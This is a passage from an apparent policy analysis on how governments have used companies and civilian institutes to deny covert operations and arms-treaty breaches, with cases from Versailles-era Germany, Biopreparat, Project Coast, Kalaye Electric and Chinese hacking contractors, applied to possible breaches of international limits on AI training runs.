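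The Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, in which CIA-trained exiles invaded Cuba, fits the state model, while the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s fits the executive model. Ronald Reagan's staff sold arms to Iran and passed some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the payments to the rebels so that the president could deny knowing about them. If that testimony was right, Reagan was telling the truth when he denied knowing about the payments, even though his own staff had made them.

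After a breach of an AI limit, a government following the state model would tell its treaty partner that the company had acted alone. Under the executive model, the leader's staff would have kept the training run out of the leader's papers, and once it was exposed the leader would express surprise and dismiss an official. The leader's denial would be aimed mainly at voters and legislators or, in China, at the rest of the Party leadership. It does little to excuse the state, but it might keep a summit from being cancelled.

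### Denials that few people believe

*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that plausible deniability was already a myth in its Cold War heyday. American newspapers reported on the exiles' training camps before the Bay of Pigs landing. In the 1980s, senators toured the Afghan border to see a war that the CIA was supposedly funding in secret. Egypt's President Nasser sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret campaign against his interests in Yemen. British officials were more realistic about deniability. In 1964, a government committee distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's part, from "deniable" ones, in which ministers could still deny it in Parliament despite some evidence.

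To explain why such denials persist, Cormac and Aldrich distinguish visibility from acknowledgement. A state can let its rival see what it is doing, and so show resolve, without admitting anything that would push the rival towards open war. Doubt also slows an alliance's response. If NATO members disagree about whether Russia was behind an attack, the damage may be done before they act. Exposure can even make a leader more popular at home. John F. Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82% after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed.

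An implausible denial is therefore aimed less at the victim than at others deciding how to respond. The theory predicts that a government accused of breaching an AI limit would keep denying its role whatever evidence its rival published, and would focus on persuading states that had not yet decided whether to join sanctions. It would also have reason to keep denying the breach because admitting it would release its rival from the cap. The benefit of showing resolve would mostly disappear, since a government secretly training a forbidden model does not want its rival to notice.

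Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge that their evidence is incomplete, because historians can only study the operations that came to light. Nobody knows how many denials were never tested. Many of their best examples are also small wars, which are among the hardest operations to hide.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, asked cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to various attacks. Some were carried out by a state's own forces and others by a proxy (an outside group acting for the state), and some were cyber operations. Deniable attacks made the cadets more willing to escalate, but by milder means. Sukin and Hedgecock also describe survey experiments by Scott Williamson, in which people wanted to retaliate as hard against proxies as against the states behind them, but blamed a state less if it had used a proxy. A government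 that breaks an AI limit through a company might therefore face a lighter penalty rather than none. The comparison is loose, because the cadets were reacting to attacks rather than to a secret training run.

### Rivals who keep quiet

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war, as aircrew or on anti-aircraft guns. American intelligence soon found out, but Washington decided not to tell the public. Austin Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) calls this "tacit collusion". Both governments feared that publicity would create demands for retaliation that would be hard to resist, so they kept the fighting between them secret. A Lawfare review of Carson's later book, *Secret Wars*, notes that the cooperation was mostly unspoken.

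In Carson's account, the denial is meant for hawks on both sides, and the rival helps to maintain it. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020), the reviewer John Schuessler reported that the theory correctly explained 12 of the book's 16 interventions. But he also saw a tension in the theory, because it is odd that hawks would have enough influence to bring about a bigger war if that war would be terrible for everyone. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, wondered why a public denial matters so much when everyone concerned knows the truth.

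Applied to an AI limit, Carson's theory predicts that a government that discovered a breach would complain privately, if at all, and might secretly start a forbidden training run of its own. It would be most likely to keep quiet if it feared that publicity would lead to calls for an attack on the data centre.

Carson and Allison Carnegie extended the argument to treaties in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018). They asked why a government that supports a treaty would hide another country's violation of it. One reason is that publicity may convince other members that violations are common and do little harm to a country's reputation. Another is that publicity may lead a neighbour to decide it needs the forbidden weapon for its own defence.

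The formal model has an enforcer, a violator and a third state that depends on the enforcer for information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the third state gains 5 from complying. Breaking the rules would bring it 3 in domestic benefits, plus 4 in security if the violator had also broken them. If the third state knows about the violation, breaking the rules is worth 3 + 4 = 7, so it breaks them. If it only suspects a violation and puts the chance at 30%, breaking the rules is worth 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2, so it keeps complying. The enforcer should therefore keep quiet if it cannot make the violator stop, but reveal what it knows if publicity would.

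Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with 13 cases of nuclear proliferation, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In each, officials saw little hope of reversing the programme and a serious risk that others would copy it. Henry Kissinger said in 1969, when Israel was thought to have a bomb, that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States publicised the other eight cases. It expected pressure to work in six of those, including South Korea. It did not expect pressure to work in Brazil and Argentina, but thought other countries were unlikely to copy them.

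The theory fits a small set of cases impressively well, but it may not carry over to AI. It assumes an enforcer that would rather tolerate one violation than see several. In 1969 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and lost little by tolerating Israel's. A government that obeyed an AI cap and caught its main rival exceeding it would be falling behind, so it would have a strong reason to leave the agreement or cheat in return. It might still keep the discovery secret, to hide its own response or to protect its sources. Outsiders therefore could not take a lack of accusations as evidence that everyone was complying.

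### A capability that has to stay hidden

Most of this theory concerns operations that produce a visible effect. Warner (2019), in *A Matter of Trust*, distinguishes covert activities, which have visible effects but a hidden sponsor, from clandestine ones, where the sponsor tries to hide both the effects and its own role. A covert operation needs secrecy mainly until it has achieved its aim. For example, a government overthrown in a coup does not return to power when a newspaper names the foreign sponsor a year later.

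Cheating on an AI limit is clandestine in Warner's sense. The cheating government wants a capability that its rival lacks, and it keeps that advantage only while the rival obeys the cap, so it may have to hide the breach for years. If the rival discovers the run halfway through, it can demand a halt or start a run of its own. Warner also argues that covert action stays secret only while it stays small, and a run on 350,000 chips is very large.

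The difference may matter in American law too. Since the 1970s Congress has required the president to approve each covert action in a document called a finding, which makes it harder for a president to deny knowing about it. But a 1991 law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad. A secret training run in Texas would probably fall outside that definition, and other secrecy rules would apply, so the president might never sign a finding for it.

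A cheating government would also have to explain its results. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) models a government that can reach its goal either by a public action or by a secret one that its audience dislikes and only sometimes detects. The public action provides a cover story if it could have produced the same outcome. A laboratory known for efficient training methods could credit them for a model that seemed too capable to have been trained within the cap.

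Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, shows how long a company can keep a government's secret. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had many of the machines built so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed the full story in February 2020.

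Crypto AG's secret survived several scares. Argentina became suspicious during the Falklands War in 1982, but a company representative reassured its officials. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. In 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported that American codebreakers had rigged the machines. Some customers cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran kept buying. The truth was hard to believe even after it was published, because Crypto AG was a real business with real engineers, few of whom knew who owned it.

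But the Soviet Union and China, the CIA's most wary rivals, never bought the machines. The cover worked on customers who had no strong reason to suspect the company. A laboratory used to break an AI limit would have to deceive rivals as wary as these.

The Swiss government's role shows why a claim of ignorance can be hard to judge. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. The service did not tell ministers at the time, and the government learned of it only in late 2019. For years, Swiss ministers could have honestly denied knowing about it, although officials working for them knew.

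A company founded today might not keep such a secret for 48 years, as Crypto AG did. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that an operation can now be exposed in many more ways. Private investigators, for instance, discovered that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had given its operatives consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade. Crypto AG also needed no more electricity than any other small manufacturer, so its power use would not have drawn attention.

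### Hackers for hire

Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) is the standard work on how states use private hackers. Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three relationships. In delegation, the state gives a proxy a task and keeps close control. In orchestration, it supplies money or other help to hackers who share its aims, without giving detailed orders. In sanctioning, according to Lawfare's review of the book, the state enables hackers by ignoring what they do; the term does not refer to penalties here. Delegation corresponds to a directed breach of an AI limit and sanctioning to a tolerated one, with orchestration in between.

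In Maurer's account, China has moved through all three. It passively supported patriotic hackers until about 2003, organised some of them into militia units over the next decade, and has since tried to bring them under closer control. Russia still uses the full range. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* describes some groups with links to the GRU, others that the authorities sponsor at arm's length or quietly tolerate, and others that merely share the Kremlin's aims. According to Chatham House (2026), this disorder suits Moscow because it confuses outsiders about who did what.

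The United States has already accused China of using hired hackers to break an agreement between them. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The word "knowingly" allowed a government to say that a company had acted without its knowledge. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men who worked for a company in Tianjin, Huaying Haitai, with stealing commercial secrets in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. American and British officials said China had broken its word. China's foreign ministry replied that the government had never taken part in such theft or supported anyone who did.

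In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai security firm, on a public website. The leak gave the best view inside one of these companies. It included contracts, sales brochures and chats in which staff complained about their pay. Two employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the police were investigating the leak, which was good evidence that the documents were real. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter and that the country opposed all cyberattacks.

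In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight people from i-Soon and two police officers. According to prosecutors, the firm did business with at least 43 state security and police bureaus and charged them between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Officials ordered some of the intrusions in advance, but in other cases i-Soon picked the target itself and then looked for a bureau to buy what it had stolen.

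That second way of working does not fit Maurer's scheme very well. No official ordered those thefts, and the buyers may not have known about them beforehand, but the company stole the data because it expected the state to pay. An AI laboratory could likewise exceed a training cap on its own initiative, expecting the army to want the model. The government could then truthfully deny ordering the run, although its habit of buying had encouraged it.

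### What the accusations led to

Salt Typhoon is the name Western companies and governments use for a group of hackers who broke into American telephone companies and, in some cases, reached the communications of politicians. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, Sichuan Juxinhe, over the intrusions. That August, agencies from 13 countries said that Juxinhe and two other companies, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, supplied China's army and Ministry of State Security. The agencies published plenty of technical detail to help defenders, but little about how they had tied the companies to the state.

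| Company | What it is accused of | Public accusation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huaying Haitai | Employing hackers who stole trade secrets for state security | United States and allies, December 2018 | Criminal charges; EU sanctions in 2020 |
| Integrity Technology Group | Supporting state hackers | United States, September 2024 | US sanctions in January 2025; British in December 2025; EU in March 2026 |
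| Sichuan Juxinhe | Taking part in Salt Typhoon | United States, January 2025; 13 countries, August 2025 | US sanctions |
| i-Soon | Selling stolen data to police and state security | United States, March 2025 | Criminal charges; British sanctions in December 2025; EU in March 2026 |

Beijing has rejected these accusations, usually by calling them smears and accusing the United States of worse hacking. Shanghai-listed Integrity told investors that the American sanctions had no factual basis. Beijing does not appear to have said in any of the four cases that a company hacked foreigners without permission. This counts against the simple prediction from Poznansky's state model that a government will disown its agent. Blaming the company would mean admitting that the intrusions had happened, and other governments would then expect a prosecution. Beijing would find it harder to deny the existence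 of a data centre full of chips, so in an AI case it might have to blame the company instead.

Chinese officials have apparently been less guarded in private. The Wall Street Journal reported that they commented on Volt Typhoon, a separate campaign against American infrastructure, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took their remarks as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan. Beijing still denied the campaign in public. If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, this is the kind of visible but unacknowledged threat that Cormac and Aldrich describe.

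Justin Canfil, a political scientist, argued in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) that states may no longer benefit from using proxies in cyberspace. In Canfil's account, victims have become more willing to blame the suspected sponsor, so a state takes on the risks of employing outsiders but gets little protection. Canfil had called this protection an "illusion" in 2016, in a passage quoted in *Projecting Power* (2020), a review of Maurer's book. The Chinese cases support Canfil's point about blame, since foreign governments named the Ministry of State Security or the police along with the companies.

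The evidence on punishment is less clear. Sanctions targeted the companies, whose staff bore most of the personal risk. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, which accused him of hacking for Shanghai's state security bureau while working for another contractor. The Ministry of State Security itself faced few consequences. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had dropped a plan to sanction it over Salt Typhoon, for fear of upsetting the trade truce with China.

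American officials showed that restraint because China could retaliate in trade, not because the companies gave it cover. They had no doubt who was responsible. When the United States accused serving Chinese army officers of hacking in 2014 and 2020, with no company involved, it also brought criminal charges and did little else. After a breach of an AI limit, the accuser might likewise be certain that the other government was behind it and still decide that a serious penalty would do too much harm to its own interests.

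Maurer expected heavy penalties to make governments control their hackers more tightly, and light penalties, like those imposed so far, to make the hackers invest a little more in hiding.

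## Arms treaties broken through companies and civilian institutes

Outsiders have seldom seen the orders behind state-sponsored hacking. Some older breaches of arms treaties are better documented, because the regime fell and its files survived, insiders talked, or inspectors got into the sites. Germany, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iran all did forbidden work through companies or institutes that looked civilian, and historians know roughly who funded and directed it.

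### German submarines and guns after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) banned Germany from having tanks or submarines, even commercial submarines, and from exporting arms. Germany could make weapons only in factories that the Allies had approved, and an Allied control commission could demand documents and supervise the destruction of machinery. The treaty was also German law. At the trial of managers from the steel and arms company Krupp, prosecutors quoted a 1927 memorandum in which the Defence Ministry's own lawyers warned that members of the government could face trial for helping to prepare a larger army (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for NMT 10*, 1947).

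In 1922 three German shipyards, one of them owned by Krupp, funded a submarine design firm in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), according to RealClearHistory's *Here's How U-Boats, Crews Were Prepped for Action* (2022). IvS won orders from foreign navies, including one from Turkey for two boats. German officers used the firm to keep designers in practice and to try out boats they could not build at home. In 1926 they arranged for a yard in Cadiz, Spain, to build one as a prototype. Erich Raeder, who later commanded the German navy, said it had tried to keep to the letter of the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty's wording partly supported him, because it banned building or acquiring submarines "in Germany".

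Much of the money came from Captain Walther Lohmann, who ran the navy's transport division and its secret funds. According to the CIA's declassified history *The Lohmann Affair*, these funds included at least $25 million from the sale of warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Lohmann paid through a Berlin bank he had bought a controlling interest in. Naval headquarters kept in touch with IvS through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. Lohmann's superiors approved most of his projects at the start, but he began some without telling even the navy's commander. He had picked the only auditor, who had no authority to question his spending.

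It is less clear who was behind Krupp's work on guns. The only guns the Allies allowed the company to make were those with a calibre above 17 centimetres. Its head, Gustav Krupp, kept his weapons designers together while the factories made padlocks, milk cans and locomotives. During the Second World War he boasted that this had duped the Allied inspectors. Krupp also took a large stake in Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, and supplied it with patents and engineers. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants* reprints a 1942 memorandum in which Gustav Krupp's confidential secretary linked Bofors to the company's efforts to follow artillery work abroad. The secretary also wrote that the company had produced artillery material partly beyond the treaty's limits. Another manager recalled that the company had built tanks since 1928.

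In 1940 Krupp told the German high command that it had kept up its arms expertise "without government orders" and at a cost of several hundred million marks. The company was asking for higher prices, so it had good reason to play down any help from the state. But Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, recalled in a private letter to Gustav Krupp that he had released considerable state funds to preserve German arms technology at the company. Wirth may have wanted credit, but he could cite a 1921 letter from a Krupp director confirming the arrangement. On this evidence, the government supported Krupp's breaches but did not necessarily order them.

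Lohmann's other investments led to his exposure. He had tried to make money for the secret projects by selling bacon to the British, and he had put more than $2.5 million into a failing film company. In August 1927 Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the Berliner Tageblatt, exposed the navy's subsidies to the film company with help from a resentful former director. Wenkel apparently knew nothing about the submarines. The cabinet suspended Lohmann, put pressure on the newspaper, and presented the affair to parliament as a financial scandal. The defence minister and the navy's commander resigned over it.

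Ernst Schneller, a Communist deputy, correctly told parliament that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping, in preparation for a joint attack on the Soviet Union, and hardly anyone took him seriously. The foreign press missed the breach of the treaty. According to the CIA history, it is more likely that policymakers in London and Paris ignored the affair than that their intelligence services failed to notice it. That would fit Carson's idea of tacit collusion, but the judgement is based on German and American files, without British or French ones.

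The scandal made the government better at evading the treaty. The cabinet set up a commission that included the finance minister to approve the armed forces' secret projects, and annual spending on illegal work rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. In a secret official history, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*, Captain Schuessler (1937) described the measures up to 1927 as taken "behind the back of the Reich Government" and those after 1933 as led by the government. This account made both the navy and Hitler look good, but Wirth's letter suggests that at least one earlier chancellor had known about similar work. Hitler announced German rearmament openly in March 1935, and the first of the navy's new submarines entered service that June, 13 years after the shipyards had founded IvS.

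### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it that year and ratified it in 1975. In 1973, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that it had about forty research and production sites, and that roughly half the staff developed new weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes.

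The Defence Ministry was in charge. In 1974 it offered the chemist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists to recruit, supposedly for basic research. Pasechnik realised what the laboratory was for only after it was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that many other bodies took part, including the ministries of agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences, the Party's Central Committee and the KGB. Alibek stood to profit from the book, but his account of the organisation agrees with Pasechnik's. Neither man could say much about decisions at the top, because even Biopreparat's managers lacked the necessary clearance.

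Western governments suspected Soviet violations long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Washington raised its doubts publicly in 1980. The site belonged to the army, so the accident revealed little about Biopreparat. The University of Kent's *Biopreparat* credits Pasechnik and Alibek with revealing how large the programme was. Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat was created, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

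The British and American governments protested to Moscow in May 1990, but kept the protest private because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Biopreparat helped write the Soviet denial. When Alibek delivered the draft to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew none of it was true. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and their hosts again denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says it continued under Russia at least into the 1990s. Russia now says it does no illegal work of this kind, but Western officials still have doubts, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

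### Project Coast

South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in November 1975. In 1981 its defence minister approved a secret chemical and biological weapons programme called Project Coast. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) reconstructs the programme from military documents, testimony to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, and the trial of Wouter Basson, the army doctor who ran it.

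South Africa's state arms manufacturer thought the work too sensitive, so the armed forces created their own companies. Delta G Scientific opened in April 1982 to work on chemicals, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) followed in November to work on biology. A third company, Infladel, passed them money from a secret defence account. RRL's work clearly broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Delta G's work probably broke no treaty at the time, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons and states did not sign a ban on making them until 1993.

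South Africa used companies partly because Basson had toured other countries' programmes and reported that they did their offensive research through civilian fronts, which was not true of Western ones. Daan Goosen, RRL's first managing director, testified that a company could attract better scientists than army pay would, and that its staff could mix freely with foreign colleagues. A company could also buy substances that a military unit could not. Delta G had about 120 employees, and RRL had about 43 professional and technical staff. All of them had to sign secrecy papers, which alerted most of them to the army's involvement.

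A committee led by the head of the armed forces supervised the programme but met only about once a year. General Niel Knobel, the project manager, said its members did not want to know whom Basson dealt with abroad. Gould and Folb could not establish whether the generals really knew so little or were protecting themselves, but they had no doubt that military and political leaders shared responsibility, since the defence minister heard about all major developments and the president at least knew the programme existed. This arrangement is close to Poznansky's executive model of deniability.

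In August 1991 the armed forces "sold" Delta G and RRL to their managers and workers. Britain and the United States complained privately about the programme in 1994, shortly before South Africa's first democratic election. It formally ended in 1995, according to Gould and Folb's later book, *Project Coast*. The public learned the details after January 1997, when police arrested Basson with ecstasy and found trunks of project documents. *The secrecy of science* (Mail & Guardian, 2003) noted that Goosen was among the scientists who volunteered information to the commission.

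Knobel told the commission in 1998 that the armed forces had never considered an offensive biological capability. One document from Basson's trunks listed poisons that RRL had supplied to police and military agents, and Knobel identified some of the items as assassination weapons.

### Kalaye Electric

Since 1974 Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran must report its nuclear material and the places where it keeps or uses that material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explained that the agreement does not oblige Iran to declare a workshop that only makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But Iran did have to report testing centrifuges with uranium.

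Iranian officials said that the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, whose name means "electric goods", was a watch factory. Iran Watch, an American research project, lists it as a state-owned company under Iran's atomic energy organisation, which also ran the enrichment programme. According to an IAEA report from August 2003, Iranian officials eventually told inspectors that Iran had decided to develop centrifuges in 1985 and had concentrated the work at Kalaye from 1997 to 2002.

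The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, was the first to name the site publicly, on 20 February 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005). The IAEA asked about it within days. Iran admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied that anyone had used uranium there. In March, Iranian officials kept inspectors out of one building, saying nobody had the keys. They opened the whole site in May but refused to allow sampling until August, by which time workers had removed equipment and moved internal walls.

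The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. On 21 October, eight months after the exiles had named the site, Iran admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium gas. Its officials had earlier said that the missing 1.9 kilograms of gas had leaked from faulty valves. In its November report the IAEA criticised Iran's "policy of concealment" but said it had so far found no evidence that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme.

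### Front companies, real businesses and state bodies

The covers differed in who owned them and in whether they did any ordinary business.

| Cover | What it was | Who controlled the secret work | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IvS | Private design firm created for the purpose, with real customers | The German navy | A journalist in 1927, in part; captured files after 1945 |
| Krupp | Long-established private company | Its owners, with state money and encouragement | Mainly captured files after 1945 |
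| Biopreparat | State body with a civilian name and some civilian work | The Defence Ministry | A defector, 1989 |
| RRL and Delta G | Companies created for the purpose and private only in form | The armed forces | Foreign governments privately in 1994; documents and witnesses from 1997 |
| Kalaye Electric | State-owned company with a false trade | Iran's atomic energy organisation | An exile group, then inspectors, 2003 |

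Only Krupp was a real private business that had existed long before its secret task. It already had the staff and machinery, as well as ordinary products to show inspectors. It also had its own interests, and in 1940 it used its past breaches to argue for better prices. The German navy also had trouble with the remaining outside shareholders of Lohmann's bank. Their anger about their losses made the cabinet fear that one of them would talk.

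A company created for the purpose avoids that problem, but its finances make it easier to trace to the state. RRL and Delta G depended on military contracts to survive, so anyone who saw their accounts could have worked out whom they served. Biopreparat and Kalaye gave their governments the least protection from blame. Neither the Soviet nor the Iranian government tried to describe them as independent once outsiders knew what they did, and such a claim would have been hard to believe.

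The four governments denied that the forbidden work existed. None of them seems to have told a treaty partner that a company had broken the rules without permission, though other governments have said so in other cases. At home, the German cabinet and the South African generals shifted blame onto individual officers, Lohmann and Basson respectively, rather than onto companies.

The covers were mainly useful for getting the work done. IvS gave German designers access to foreign shipyards, the South African companies could hire and buy more freely than the army, and Pasechnik might have refused a post in an openly military laboratory. These benefits are much better documented than any benefit from deniability.

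### Whether the covers delayed detection or softened the response

The covers probably delayed detection, though it is hard to say by how much. Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for 16 years, but the Soviet Union was a closed country and the convention had no inspectors, so a military programme might have stayed hidden as long. The army's own biological sites never opened to foreign inspectors, even after Biopreparat's did. In Iran the false line of business seems to have mattered more, because inspectors had no reason to ask about a watch factory until someone tipped them off, though after that it gave Iran only another eight months.

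There is little sign that using companies and civilian institutes as cover softened other governments' responses, which diplomatic convenience explains better than doubt about who was responsible. Britain and France did nothing about IvS, but by the late 1920s they had little interest in enforcing the Treaty of Versailles, and the control commission had left Germany in early 1927. Foreign governments kept their protests over Biopreparat private out of concern for Gorbachev. In South Africa's case, they complained when the government that had started the programme was about to leave office. The UN Security Council did not sanction Iran until 2006, mainly because European governments were negotiating with Tehran and other powers were reluctant to impose sanctions.

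People with inside knowledge did more than inspectors to expose the cover organisations. A former film company director, a Soviet scientist and an Iranian exile group each provided the first important lead, in public or to a foreign government, in the German, Soviet and Iranian cases. It is unclear what alerted London and Washington to South Africa. Documents then provided most of the detail on Germany and South Africa. Inspectors did not make the first discovery in any of the four cases, and at Krupp they supervised the destruction of about 10,000 machines and other installations while the company kept its designers at work. But at Kalaye they proved what had been a rumour, because they could take samples and compare the results with Iran's declarations.

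Two arguments against an AI limit also cite these cases. R Street cites the Soviet and South African breaches and says that the countries complying with the convention never anticipated the cheating. That is too strong for the Soviet case, since Washington had voiced suspicions ten years before its protest of May 1990. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's evasion of Versailles, which fits poorly with their argument about the rule of law. During most of that evasion, Germany was a parliamentary democracy with working courts, and the treaty was part of its law. Krupp and the shipyards still helped to evade it, with the state's encouragement. The precedent better supports the view that any government might cheat through a company, although Versailles was an imposed treaty that most Germans hated.

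### The covers that never failed

These covers are all known because they failed. The number of schemes that remain secret is unknown, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often such schemes are discovered.

The same problem makes covers seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments had set up ten covers, that four had come to light after an average of ten years, and that the other six had stayed secret for thirty years so far. Someone who knew only about the first four would conclude that covers last ten years on average. The average over all ten is already (4 × 10 + 6 × 30) ÷ 10 = 22 years, and it is still rising. Crypto AG broke no arms treaty, but it kept its owners secret for almost half a century, which suggests that covers can last that long.

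Some failed covers are probably missing from the record as well. If a government discovered a rival's front company early and got it closed with a private complaint, neither side would have had much reason to publicise it. Carnegie and Carson found this kind of silence about several nuclear programmes. Enough such cases would make covers less reliable than the famous ones suggest, but no one can tell whether they outnumber the covers still undiscovered.

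The record also depends heavily on the fall of the regimes involved. Most of what historians know about Krupp, Biopreparat and Project Coast came out after Nazi Germany's defeat, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the end of apartheid. By contrast, the Islamic Republic was still in power when the IAEA investigated Kalaye, and the evidence about who gave the orders in that case comes mostly from the accused government.

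## Governments that blamed their companies, and whether they were believed

In 1996 Chinese leaders told Washington that they had not known about a state-owned company's sale of nuclear equipment. The US government dropped its threat of sanctions, although the head of the CIA thought Chinese officials had probably approved the sale. Pakistan, West Germany, Japan and Norway have also blamed companies or individuals for forbidden exports. How Washington treated these governments depended surprisingly little on how much each seemed to have known.

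### Ring magnets for Pakistan

In February 1996 the Washington Times revealed that the China National Nuclear Corporation had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Intelligence experts believed the magnets were for centrifuge bearings, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2006). The reporter who broke the story wrote, in an account published by the Hoover Institution, that China had completed the $70,000 deal in December 1994 and that the NSA learned of it from an intercepted message.

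China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Its negotiators argued that ring magnets were not on the treaty's list of restricted components. American officials agreed but said the sale broke the spirit of the treaty, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*.

American law required sanctions if the Chinese government had "willfully" helped Pakistan's bomb programme. The evidence of the sale was strong, so the decision depended on who in Beijing knew about it. John Deutch, the CIA director, reportedly told a White House meeting that officials at some level had probably approved it, and the defence secretary agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative's office replied that there was no solid proof. Those agencies also looked after American business, and sanctions might have hurt Boeing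 and Westinghouse, which had pending deals with the accused corporation.

Chinese officials would neither confirm nor deny the sale, but said any such deal would have been too routine to interest their superiors. On 10 May the State Department announced that there would be no sanctions. Its spokesman, quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997), said senior Chinese policymakers had given assurances that they were unaware of the transfer. China promised not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors did not monitor.

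At a U.S. Senate hearing in April 1997, Senator Ted Stevens asked Robert Einhorn of the State Department whether he really believed the Chinese. Einhorn said it was credible that the central leadership had not known about the magnet sale. The sale was tiny, China's export rules treated the magnets as ordinary commercial goods, and Chinese companies often sold sensitive civilian goods without asking anyone senior. Beijing had also told the Americans that it had removed and penalised the official responsible. Einhorn thought it had done so out of embarrassment at the publicity.

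Einhorn first said that the sale was not wilful. When Senator Carl Levin asked whether the United States had actually concluded this, Einhorn corrected himself and said that it had been unable to decide. Because the law required proof, being unable to decide had the same effect as believing Beijing.

Deutch and Einhorn may not have disagreed, because Deutch was talking about officials "at some level" and Einhorn about the central leadership. Somebody in the nuclear industry's bureaucracy could have approved the sale without telling the leaders. A witness told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2001 that the magnets were the best example of a grey area in which a sale may not "require or desire" high-level approval. The word "desire" raises the possibility that leaders prefer not to be asked.

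Later evidence is mixed. In October 1996 the press reported a CIA finding that the subsidiary behind the magnet sale had also sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment. The CIA reportedly thought that the later deal had probably needed senior approval and that Chinese officials planned to file false papers about the equipment's destination. That makes it harder to believe that the Chinese government did not know about the magnets, though approval of one sale does not prove approval of another. But in 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators that Chinese organisations were involved in Pakistani and Iranian weapons programmes, in some cases without their government's knowledge.

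No public document shows who approved the magnet sale. A recent history from the American Foreign Service Association nevertheless calls it "unauthorized", as if Beijing's account had been confirmed.

Beijing could hardly argue that its export controls were good enough after saying that it did not know what its companies were selling. Washington made better controls a condition for letting American companies sell nuclear technology to China. Beijing issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and rules on dual-use nuclear goods in June 1998.

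### A. Q. Khan's confession

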